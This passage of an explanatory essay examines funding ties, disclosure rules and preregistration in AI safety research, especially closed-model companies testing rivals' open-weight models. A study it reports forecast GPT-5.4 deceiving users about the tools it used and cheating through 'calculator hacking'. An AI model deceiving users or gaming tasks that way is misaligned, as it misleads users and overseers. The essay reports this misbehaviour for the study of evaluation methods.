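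A SecureBio employee, who disclosed funding from Open Philanthropy, added that biosecurity researchers often have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn replied that an organisation asking for laws based on secret evidence must be "absolutely above reproach" and should pay trusted critics to work with it.

A researcher at another organisation supported by Open Philanthropy recalled only one case in which the funder had proposed a project. 1a3orn had cited a paper on the other side, which argued that knowledge was not the main obstacle to making biological weapons, and Open Philanthropy had also supported its author's institute. Others objected that the policy paper did not claim existing models were too risky to release. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the distinction between current and future models, but quoted the policy paper's advice to assume that the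 next generation could pose extreme risks.

The criticism of the experiments holds up, since one of the researchers largely accepted it. The suspicion about the money is harder to assess. Industrial selection can occur even when researchers choose their own projects, because it doesn't require instructions from the funder. But the same funder also supported an institute that produced contrary work, which is evidence against the idea that it paid only for one answer. 1a3orn had a position too, and in the same discussion wrote of worries about bans on open models.

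Researchers later made the missing comparisons, with mixed results. In the 2026 laboratory trial, AI made no significant difference to novices' success, which supports 1a3orn's doubt that information was the main obstacle. In the trial of biology tasks on a computer, people with AI were much more accurate than people with only internet access, which supports the co-author's forecast that AI would become more useful than a search engine. Neither trial isolated what open-weight models add, so the policy paper's main question remains unanswered.

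### Do opposed interests cancel out?

If some parties exaggerate the danger and others play it down, a reader might hope that the average is about right. Suppose a model really raises novices' success at a harmful task by 10 percentage points. One side's studies report 15 points and the other's report 5. If each side publishes the same number of studies, the average is 10. If the first side can afford four times as many, the average is 13:

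(4 × 15 + 1 × 5) / 5 = 13

Adding more studies in the same proportion would make the average look more precise, but it would stay at 13.

It is unclear which side has more money for research on the dangers of open models. Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion on open models, more than 2,000 times the grants 1a3orn listed, but that money is not specifically for studying their safety. Closed-model companies also have large budgets, and their own staff do much of this research, so it doesn't appear in grant records.

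The parties can also share a bias. Closed-model companies, open-weight developers, Nvidia and nonprofits that raise money to study AI's dangers all benefit when AI looks powerful. If they all overstate what models can do, averaging their results will not correct the error. Artzi argues that every side keeps the debate shallow to avoid complications that don't serve its goals. If so, some important questions may get little research from anyone.

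Exclusive data is a harder problem than money. Only Anthropic can see how people misuse Claude, and Z.ai knows what its pre-release tests of GLM-5.3 found. Suppose a company has five alarming results and five reassuring ones, and publishes only the alarming ones. Its rivals would gladly publish the others, but they don't have them and couldn't get them however much money they spent.

1a3orn ran into this limit. The methods of the published experiments were public, so an outsider without special access could spot the missing control group and get a co-author to concede the point. But 1a3orn could say nothing about Anthropic's 150 hours of testing except that nobody outside the company could see the data.

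## Do researchers disclose company ties, and does disclosure help?

1a3orn could trace the funding behind the bioterrorism research because Open Philanthropy publishes a list of its grants. Companies seldom publish such complete records, so readers usually depend on authors to declare their own ties. Medicine has had disclosure rules for decades. AI conferences addressed disclosure later, and their rules differ widely.

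### What medicine requires

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' member journals require authors to use its standard disclosure form, according to DergiPark's *Conflicts of Interest*, a journal's copy of the rules. Authors list who supported the work, along with other interests from the previous three years, including consulting fees, paid travel, patents, and stock or stock options. IADR's *Ethics Corner* (2026), from an international association of dental researchers, also lists stock ownership, funding and consulting fees. It recognises intellectual conflicts too, which arise when a researcher already favours a particular outcome.

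In the United States, readers of medical research can check some of what authors declare. Since 2013, drug and medical device makers have had to report their payments to doctors and teaching hospitals, as well as doctors' ownership stakes, and the government publishes the reports in a searchable database called Open Payments. In 2018, The New York Times and ProPublica used the database to report that José Baselga, chief medical officer of a leading New York cancer hospital, had left millions of dollars in company payments out of his disclosures in journal articles. Baselga resigned within days. No comparable database covers payments to AI researchers.

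### What AI venues require

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, and NeurIPS, one of the largest, has the strictest public disclosure rule among the main ones. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) requires the final version of every accepted paper to include two statements. One lists outside funding and support for the work, including donated computing. The other lists the authors' financial relationships over the previous 36 months with any organisation broadly relevant to the work, whatever the amount. Authors need not declare an organisation they list as their primary affiliation.

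The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) splits disclosure into two stages. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, authors declare substantive conflicts when they submit a paper. Only the senior organisers see this declaration, partly because it could reveal to reviewers who wrote the paper. If ICML accepts the paper, the authors add a brief public statement. ICML's example of a conflict is industry funding for work that evaluates or promotes the funder's own product. The general wording is broad enough to include a closed-model company's study of a rival's open-weight model, though such a study doesn't fit the example.

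The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) gives authors more discretion. Its code of ethics, last reviewed in August 2020, requires researchers to report any possible conflicts of interest, including those from funding, but does not specify where to report them. The author guidelines for its 2027 conference list conflicts and sponsorship among the topics for an optional ethics statement.

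The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, mostly uses "conflict of interest" to mean a reviewer's connection to a paper's authors, such as a shared employer or a recent joint paper. That definition protects the fairness of the review but gives readers no information about the authors' finances. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) does require authors to disclose relevant affiliations and relationships when they submit, but these disclosures are confidential. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions, rejects any paper without a section on its limitations, but its call for papers includes no request for a published statement about funding or conflicts.

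Both ICLR and ACL require authors to disclose substantial help from AI tools. Neither has an equally firm public requirement for company money.

Many AI papers first appear on arXiv, a server where researchers post work without peer review. Its *Submission Guidelines* cover file formats, licences and moderation, but do not mention funding or competing interests.

| Venue | What authors must disclose about company ties | Who can see it | Does the rule name shares? |
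|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Funding and financial relationships over 36 months, except the primary affiliation | All readers | No |
| ICML | Substantive financial and other conflicts | Senior organisers first, then all readers in summary | No |
| ICLR | Possible conflicts, with no required statement in the paper | Readers, if the authors choose | No |
| ACL | Relevant affiliations and relationships | Organisers, in confidence | No |
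| arXiv | Nothing in its guidelines | Readers, if the authors choose | No |

None of these rules mentions equity, although AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares. The broad wording at NeurIPS and ICML could cover it. But the examples at NeurIPS are jobs, speaking fees, travel and donated hardware, and the handbook's wording is "all sources of revenue paid or promised to be paid", so an author could reasonably doubt whether shares that pay no dividend count as revenue. Authors who list the company as their primary affiliation can leave it out of the declaration, and many would assume this exemption covers its shares.

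If an employee holds $2 million in shares and a new restriction on open-weight models raises the company's value by 1%, the employee gains $20,000. That is far more than a typical speaking fee, which NeurIPS does name in its disclosure rules. Employees of Nvidia or Moonshot who write in favour of open models may have a similar financial stake in avoiding such restrictions.

Conference rules also don't cover much of what companies publish about open-weight models. Each company decides what to declare in documents it releases itself, such as Anthropic's GLM-5.3 analysis and espionage report, and OpenAI's gpt-oss model card.

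### How often authors leave ties out

The most thorough count of company ties comes from research on social media. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft, which all own social media platforms. They counted a tie if, within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years, an author had worked for one of the companies, received its funding or published with its employees.

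They found such ties for 49% of the articles. Readers could learn of a tie from the article itself, through an affiliation, a competing-interests statement or the acknowledgements, in only 20% of all the articles. Authors therefore disclosed ties in about four of every ten articles that had them. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie. The disclosure rate did not clearly improve over time.

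Joint work was the most common type of tie. The mix of ties was similar in articles that disclosed a link and articles that didn't, so authors weren't simply declaring grants and forgetting collaborations. Some may still not have thought of a past paper with a Microsoft researcher as a competing interest, which would make their omissions less troubling.

The true figure may be well above 49%, because public records miss many company ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Neither public records nor CVs reliably cover shareholdings, consulting or unrestricted gifts.

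Only 21% of authors in the field had company ties, and the most heavily supported tenth accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. But authors with six or more articles in these journals almost always had a tie, and articles with ties received about twice as much attention, measured by citations, news coverage and use in policy documents. The companies may have sought out prominent scientists, or their data and money may have helped scientists become prominent.

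Editors and reviewers had ties too. Of 80 academic editors, 34% had at least one, and editors with a current or recent tie handled 35% of the 167 articles for which the researchers could identify an academic editor. None of these ties appeared in the published articles, though the editors may have told the journals privately. Editors with ties were handling a recent co-author's paper in 11% of the articles they oversaw, or about six articles, while editors without ties never did so. With so few cases, the difference is suggestive at best. Among 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named, about 30% had recent ties.

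Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated that about 80% of the articles had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer. This is their least certain figure because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who gave their names. They describe the other 20% as independent of industry influence, but they measured only connections, and a connected editor may not have influenced the article.

They did find that ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. This pattern fits the idea that companies direct attention towards users' choices, but the study cannot show whether money changed researchers' topics or went to people who had already chosen them.

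Bak-Coleman and colleagues declared their own interests in detail, including a $50,000 Meta grant from 2018 on which one of them was senior personnel, and Microsoft's support for a research centre that two of them belong to. They withheld their data and core code to protect the privacy of the people they studied, so outsiders would have to rebuild the dataset to check it.

No one appears to have done a similar search for AI safety research. The closest large study, *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025), counted only the affiliations that authors listed on their papers. Of 58,687 papers on language processing, 16,226 (27.65%) had at least one author from a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018 and reached 36% in 2022. In the social media study, 8% of articles had an author who worked for a company.

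Bosten and Kleinberg count each of these affiliations as a conflict of interest. Every tie they counted was visible, so their figure measures how common company authors are but not how many ties authors hide. They classed university researchers with company grants, free computing or shares as academic.

They also pointed out that ACL's code of ethics required no conflict-of-interest statement, although many journals would require one from the same researchers. They proposed a short statement or a checkbox at submission. ACL's confidential disclosure rule would not make conflicts transparent, as they wanted, because readers never see the answers. Disclosure would help mainly with papers whose authors list only a university. A paper by OpenAI staff would gain little from a statement that they work for OpenAI.

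### Three cases from AI

The best-known AI case involves FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and released in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which some of the mathematicians had not known.

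Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said Epoch AI's contract had prevented disclosure until around the time of the o3 announcement. He admitted that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch AI was keeping a separate set of problems that OpenAI could not see.

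OpenAI's access to the problems and answers mattered more than its funding. A company can fund a fair test, but one that holds the answers could gain an advantage even without training on them, for example by using the problems to choose which version of a model to present. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, but that score isn't directly comparable with the result OpenAI had announced, which came from a different version with more computing power and an earlier set of problems. Epoch AI has since published work on companies' biology tests and on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, so readers of that work have reason to know who else funds Epoch AI.

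A second case involved sceptics of early regulation. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that would be hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues found that five of its seventeen authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs. In October 2024 the article gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

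Regulation could affect all of these companies, and Meta was releasing open-weight models at the time. Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden", which goes further than their evidence. The jobs were public knowledge and easy to look up, but a busy official who saw a list of professors would probably not have searched. Casper and colleagues were also arguing against the article's position, and they reported no undisclosed ties for twelve of its authors.

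In a third, smaller case, Anthropic amended Amodei's July 2026 statement a day later to acknowledge the company's part in the research he had cited on making open-weight models safer. Without that disclosure, readers could have taken the research as outside support for his point.

Anthropic is unlikely to have hidden its role deliberately, since it would have gained credit by mentioning it. The correction was also quick and specific, and appears at the foot of the statement. But readers who saw only the first version, or news reports based on it, may never have learned of the connection.

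### What readers do with a disclosure

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) tested whether doctors use this information. They sent 503 American specialists in internal medicine short summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health, or no one as the funder.

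Doctors trusted the same trial less when a company was named as its funder. They rated it as less rigorous, had less confidence in its results and were less willing to prescribe the drug than when no funder was stated. The gap was largest between industry and government funding. The odds that doctors would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high with industry funding as with government funding (odds ratio 0.52). If 50 of 100 doctors were willing after the government-funded trial, about 34 would be willing after the industry-funded one.

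The doctors could also tell good trials from bad ones, but they discounted both by a similar amount when industry had funded them. Jeffrey Drazen, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, objected in an accompanying editorial that readers should judge a trial by its design and data. The Cochrane review partly supports the doctors, because it found that sponsored trials reported more favourable results even when they did as well as others on the usual quality checks. But readers who discount every company study by the same amount ignore the details that separate a fair comparison from an unfair one.

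Disclosure has had less effect on peer reviewers. *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (2019) reports a randomised trial by John, Loewenstein and colleagues at an emergency medicine journal, with about 3,000 reviews of nearly 1,500 manuscripts. Reviewers who received the authors' disclosures gave almost the same ratings as those who did not, even for manuscripts whose authors had reported commercial conflicts.

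The doctors read short summaries of imaginary trials, so the funder's name was one of the few things they could judge by, and they knew that someone was studying their answers, whereas the reviewers had whole manuscripts and were doing their normal work. An official who reads only the summary of an AI company's report is probably more like the doctors. The result for reviewers also suggests that ICML may lose little by keeping disclosures from its own reviewers.

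### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change how the person with the conflict behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had volunteers guess the value of the coins in a jar. The guessers saw the jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Each received advice from someone who had studied the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Some of the advisers paid for high guesses had this incentive disclosed to the guesser.

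| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | About $16 | About $14 |
| High guess, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High guess, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Guessers became more sceptical after a disclosure, guessing about $6 below the advice, compared with about $3 when they did not know of the conflict. But the advisers had raised their advice by about $4, which more than cancelled the extra caution. When conflicts were disclosed, guessers earned less and advisers earned more.

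Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. Disclosure may also give advisers a moral licence, the feeling that a listener who has been warned is responsible for the outcome.

*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but sometimes felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when people could decide in private. An official who meets a company's lobbyist may feel some of this pressure, but someone reading the company's paper alone probably won't.

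Disclosure can work better when people can avoid a conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found in *Nothing to Declare* that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict often avoided it so that they could report having none. A nonprofit evaluator can turn down a company's money for the same reason, but a company's own researchers have a conflict for as long as they work there.

None of these experiments involved AI researchers, and the advisers, unlike AI companies, never had to defend their advice in public or protect a reputation. The experiments are a reason not to treat a frank disclosure as proof of a careful study. But they give little reason to prefer secrecy, since readers can't adjust for an interest they don't know about.

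### What an affiliation leaves out

OpenAI's researchers disclosed the most important fact about their interests by putting the company's name on their gpt-oss study. Readers who follow AI know that OpenAI sells closed models, but others may not, or may not realise that DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models appear in the study, are competitors. The researchers could explain this in one extra sentence.

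An affiliation also doesn't show the extent of a researcher's ties to a company. A founder with a large shareholding and a temporary researcher with no shares can list the same company. Someone who has left the company for a university may have kept their shares but list only the university. Academics who depend on a company for free computing or special access to its models may also list only their university.

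Nejstgaard and colleagues found that in medical trials, control over the work can matter more than who paid for it. METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its account of the gpt-oss review, so readers could allow for the possibility that METR had softened its criticism.

A useful statement for a company's study of an open-weight model might therefore read: "All six authors work for a company that sells a competing closed model. Five hold its shares. Its policy staff read the paper before publication and asked for two changes." Such a statement would be easy to write and would reveal no dangerous details. But even a reader who knew every author's salary and shareholding couldn't tell whether the company had run other tests and left them out.

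## Would preregistration work for tests of open-weight models?

Readers could spot a missing test if the company had to announce every test before running it. Medicine and psychology have developed three ways to do this. Preregistration means publishing a dated plan of a study's questions, methods and analysis before anyone knows the results. A trial registry is a public database of such plans, where readers can look for studies that never led to a paper. The main US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026). For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results.

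These methods work better against some sources of bias than others:

| Source of bias | How far advance registration helps |
|---|---|
| A convenient question or comparator | Very little, though a registered report's reviewers can ask for a better one |
| Unequal elicitation | Only if the plan states the effort for each model |
| A danger threshold chosen after the results | A lot, if the plan gives a number |
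| Unpublished results | A registry reveals that the study existed; a registered report comes with a promise to publish |
| Overstated conclusions | Somewhat, because readers can compare the conclusion with the plan |
| Selective funding and access | Not at all |

### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. All the trials published from 2000 onwards were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

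| Result on the main outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant difference | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The share of trials with a benefit fell from 57% to 8%. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that earlier researchers had measured several outcomes and presented the most successful one as the main result. Registration makes this harder because researchers must name their main outcome in advance. Of the 25 registered trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so researchers might have reported almost half of the trials as successes if they had been free to choose the main outcome afterward.

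A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add anything. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out tougher comparison treatments as an explanation for the decline, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, but they did not claim that registration caused it.

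The dates in their tables raise another doubt, because 18 of the 25 registered trials were first funded before the registry opened and so must have registered partway through. Registration could still have stopped those researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it could not have influenced the original design.

Most of the later trials had some industry money or free drugs, yet few found a benefit. The institute oversaw these trials, though, and Kaplan and Irvin warned that their findings might not apply to trials that companies sponsor. Oostrom's study of psychiatric drugs is more relevant to company-sponsored trials. It found that the sponsorship gap narrowed after journals began to require registration.

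Registration also depends on someone comparing the finished paper with the plan. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that researchers routinely depart from their plans without saying so, or in ways that readers cannot easily identify.

### The Facebook election studies

Meta and a group of academics preregistered a series of studies on social media and the 2020 US election. One of them, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), reports an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, the researchers showed half of these users about a third less content from politically like-minded sources. They found no measurable effect on eight preregistered measures of political attitudes.

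The study had strong protections. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, Meta did not pay them and could not block publication, and the team registered its plan before the data became available. Even so, the paper disclosed about three dozen departures from the plan, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. Disclosing these changes was much better than hiding them, and many may have been harmless, but readers had to judge each one.

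A companion study by Guess and colleagues had a more serious problem. It compared Facebook's normal feed with one that showed the newest posts first, and found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the normal feed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that during the experiment Meta had made 63 temporary changes to the normal feed to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud, which the original paper did not report. Using other data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in an overlapping period.

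A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the newest-first feed, the normal feed showed about 59. If the temporary changes had reduced that number by 24%, the normal feed would have shown about 78 without them, which is 22% fewer than the newest-first feed instead of 41% fewer. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the dates only partly match, so the real effect could be quite different.

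Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare Meta's changes to fitting air filters in factories only while someone is measuring the pollution. The comparison describes the possible effect on the results well, but it also suggests a motive that nobody has demonstrated. Meta had an obvious reason to limit false claims after an election, whether or not a study was under way. The preregistration committed the researchers to a plan but did not stop Meta's engineers from changing the product.

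Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) described the academics in its 2020 US election research partnership as having "full operational and intellectual independence". Michael Wagner, the partnership's independent observer, found the work rigorous and trustworthy but did not consider the project a model for future partnerships. He described the arrangement as "independence by permission", a phrase he discussed in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

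Tests of open-weight models are less exposed to this problem, because a developer cannot change a copy that someone has already downloaded. The closed model in the comparison can still change, and its developer could make the open-weight model look worse by tightening the closed model's filters during the test. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) registered its pass criteria before data collection, and its software checked the model's version after every request and stopped if the version had changed. The same check would help here, though it might miss a change to filters outside the model.

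### When the company sees the results first

A registered report protects against suppressed results only if nobody has already run the study. Suppose a company privately tries four ways of comparing an open-weight model with its own, and only one makes the open-weight model look dangerous. It could submit that comparison to a journal as a plan, pass peer review, run the test again and publish a result it already knew.

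Bak-Coleman and colleagues raise this possibility about Meta, which is currently working with the Center for Open Science on registered reports that study teenagers, but they don't claim that Meta has done it. Secret rehearsals are much easier in AI than in medicine, because a drug company would need to recruit patients, while an AI company needs only a copy of the model and some computing time.

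Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest registering a test before the model to be tested exists. Researchers develop their method on current models, then register it with a rule for which future models qualify. They run the real test on the first qualifying model to be released.

Thomas and colleagues tried this with 20 models and 11 sets of prompts and settings, on questions where the researchers knew the right answer. In one task, the models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, which people had presumably written. A setup counted as manipulated if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written. There were 23 such cases, and in 17 of them the same setup did not produce the false result on the next model. In a second task, about food diaries, the false result did not recur on the next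 model in 32 of 44 cases. The protocol would have blocked about 73% of the false results across the two tasks.

Much of that success may come from filtering out luck. In the food task, the right answer was 50%, and a setup counted as manipulated if it reached 53% on 100 pairs of diaries. A model that guessed at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so about 69% of its lucky results would fall short on a second try. Still, a company that searches through many setups will find some lucky ones, and most of those would fail a fresh test.

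A closed-model company could use the same approach for the next open-weight model from, say, any of five named developers. It could not have tested weights that did not yet exist, but it could try out its tests on a developer's previous model, which might have similar weaknesses.

### Preregistration in AI research

Vaccaro argues that AI experiments need preregistration because researchers have many reasonable choices in how to run them and can run them at very low cost. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models are biased towards a number they have just seen, known as anchoring. Some versions showed a strong bias, some showed none and others showed the opposite. A researcher could report any of these results without inventing data.

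Vaccaro's template requires researchers to register their full prompts, the limits on computing and retries, and how they will treat refusals. For an open-weight model, they must also identify the exact model file and any compression. They must disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, which would reveal whether they had rehearsed the test, if they answered honestly.

Some AI safety researchers already preregister their work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a laboratory trial that the researchers registered before participants began. They registered the detailed statistical plan later, but before they could see which participants had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI companies, helped fund the work and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, though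 the funders had no authority over the design. The team published its finding of no significant difference.

OpenAI has also preregistered forecasts about one of its own closed models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, such as deceiving users about the tools it had used. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and counted the failures. After the release, they compared these forecasts with how often the model misbehaved in real use.

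Their main hypothesis was that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. The results did not support it. The forecasts were better in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a type of cheating that was 21 times as common as they had predicted.

A second hypothesis, that the forecasts would beat estimates based on OpenAI's existing tests, did better. But the p-value for this comparison changed with each version of the analysis:

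| Version | p-value |
|---|---|
| Original forecasts, registered on 6 March 2026 | 0.135 |
| Improved forecasts, registered on 20 April, after the release | 0.006 |
| After correcting errors found once the results were in | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues say that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. They also disclose that one of the errors favoured their method, and they warn readers not to treat the final p-value as confirmation. In their abstract, however, they report the success against existing tests and leave out the failure of the main hypothesis, an omission that a reader would notice by comparing the abstract with the registration.

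Only OpenAI has the user conversations, so outsiders must trust its account of when the team first saw the outcomes. Thomas and colleagues also list GPT-5.4 as released on 5 March, a day before the registration, although OpenAI says the registration came first. Time zones may explain the difference, and it matters little because the team measured real use starting a week after the release.

### Do companies' danger thresholds count?

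Several AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe how capable a model must be before they take stronger precautions. These resemble a preregistration, because the company states what would count as dangerous before it tests the model. But the descriptions are often too vague. Two careful readers could disagree about whether a given set of scores reaches OpenAI's High level in biology. OpenAI said it had registered thresholds internally for gpt-oss, but it did not disclose them.

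A company can also revise its framework, and may have a good reason, such as discovering that a test measures the wrong thing. If it keeps dated copies of the old versions public, readers can check whether it moved a threshold just as one of its models was about to cross it. But these frameworks mainly concern a company's own models and do not commit it to a fair method for testing a competitor's.

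A reporting standard could make the thresholds easier to check. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under these criteria, developers should state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what evidence would show their conclusions are wrong, and whether they preregistered those conditions. They should also describe their elicitation in detail, including any limits on time and computing. The criteria cover how clearly developers report a test, so a poor test could still meet them.

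*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied these criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports gave concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong or fully described its elicitation. But the reports came out before the standard, and companies may have improved since.

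Reed and colleagues also give an example of how much a small choice can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one correct option. When SecureBio later used a harder format, in which models had to find every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement the easier format had hidden. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation.

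### What a company could register

Suppose a closed-model company wants to know whether a new open-weight model would help hackers. Its preregistration might look like this:

| Item | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a skilled attacker complete more hacking tasks with the new model than with models already available? |
| New model | The exact published files, with refusals removed by further training |
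| Comparators | The best older open-weight model, also with refusals removed, and our own best closed model as customers use it |
| Elicitation | For each model, 200 hours of expert work, $50,000 of computing, the same tools and five attempts per task |
| Tasks | 400 tasks from an outside group, which our staff have not seen |
| Refusals | A task counts as failed if the model refuses all five times |
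| Threshold | 10 percentage points more tasks than whichever comparator does better |
| Analysis | We will report "significant added danger" if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 10 points, "no significant added danger" if it is all below 10, and "inconclusive" otherwise |
| Earlier tests | A list of every test we have already run on the new model, with results |
| Publication | Full results within 60 days; if we miss the deadline, the outside group may publish them |

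The experts would spend their 200 hours on the closed model trying to trick it into helping, as a real attacker would. Using the better comparator makes sense because an attacker can choose the most useful model available. The 10-point threshold is a judgement, and a government worried about a very severe harm might prefer a lower one.

If the better comparator completed 30% of the tasks, the possible results would include these:

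| New model's score | Difference in points (approximate 95% interval) | Registered conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 (13 to 27) | Significant added danger |
| 42% | 12 (5 to 19) | Inconclusive |
| 32% | 2 (−4 to 8) | No significant added danger |

The plan would make the most difference if the new model scored 42%. Without the plan, the company could call the model "significantly more dangerous" because the interval excludes zero, and the model's developer could reply that the difference might be as small as 5 points. Both statements would be accurate, but under the plan the company has already agreed to call this result inconclusive. Z.ai or Nvidia could use the same form if either wanted to show that an open-weight model added little danger.

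### Speed, exploration and secrecy

Companies may object that models come out too quickly for preregistration. Moonshot, for example, planned to release K3's weights only 11 days after launching the model. But a company could write almost the whole plan in advance and add the model's name later. In the period that Thomas and colleagues studied, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited an average of only 14.5 days for the next qualifying model. Their list covered four large US companies, so the wait for a leading open-weight model could be longer.

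Preregistration also works less well for exploratory research, which is often how researchers find new dangers, because they can't register a test for something they haven't thought of. They can still publish the discovery, label it as exploratory and register a follow-up. Some discoveries, such as a model's first successful attack on a realistic network, don't need a statistical test.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues worry that strict rules could favour companies over independent researchers. Independent researchers often have to reanalyse existing data, and critics may dismiss that work as exploratory, while a company with its own data and staff can preregister every study. A preregistered company study that makes an unfair comparison would still deserve less trust than a careful, unregistered independent study.

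A plan for testing biological weapons knowledge might contain dangerous details. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give such details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's statement in their public report. A company could likewise give the third party a file containing its questions and thresholds before testing. It could also publish a hash of the file, a short code computed from the contents, which would no longer match if anyone changed the file. The third party could later confirm that the company had kept to its plan. OpenAI could have used this method for its undisclosed gpt-oss thresholds.

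Enforcement may be the hardest part. Medical journals can refuse to publish an unregistered trial, but AI companies can publish their findings on their own websites. If registration is voluntary, a company can register the tests it expects to go well and run the others in private. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that governments could require technology companies to at least disclose which experiments they run on people, even if the results stay private. A similar rule for tests of competitors' models would let readers see how many results were left unpublished.

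## How much should a reader discount a closed-model company's finding?

Because companies can test rivals' models without registering a plan, readers have to judge the published findings without knowing what else the companies tried. Medical researchers have long argued over a similar problem. Some would judge a study only by its methods. Others would treat its funding as a separate risk of bias, however good the methods look. The strictest view is to set aside work by people who have a stake in the result until someone without a stake has repeated it.

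### The Cochrane exchange of 2013

In 2013 the statistician Jonathan Sterne and Lisa Bero disagreed over whether funding should be on the list of risks that Cochrane's reviewers check in each trial. Bero co-wrote both the passive-smoking study and Cochrane's review of sponsorship.

In *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, Sterne (2013) argued that skilled professionals usually run drug companies' trials, following detailed written procedures, and he saw little evidence that these trials had worse methods or more fraud than others. He thought the problems came mainly from unpublished trials, unreported outcomes and convenient comparators. Marking down each published trial would not correct for the missing ones. For example, the published trials of the flu drug Tamiflu might each be sound, but their average would mislead because it almost certainly left out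 the negative trials.

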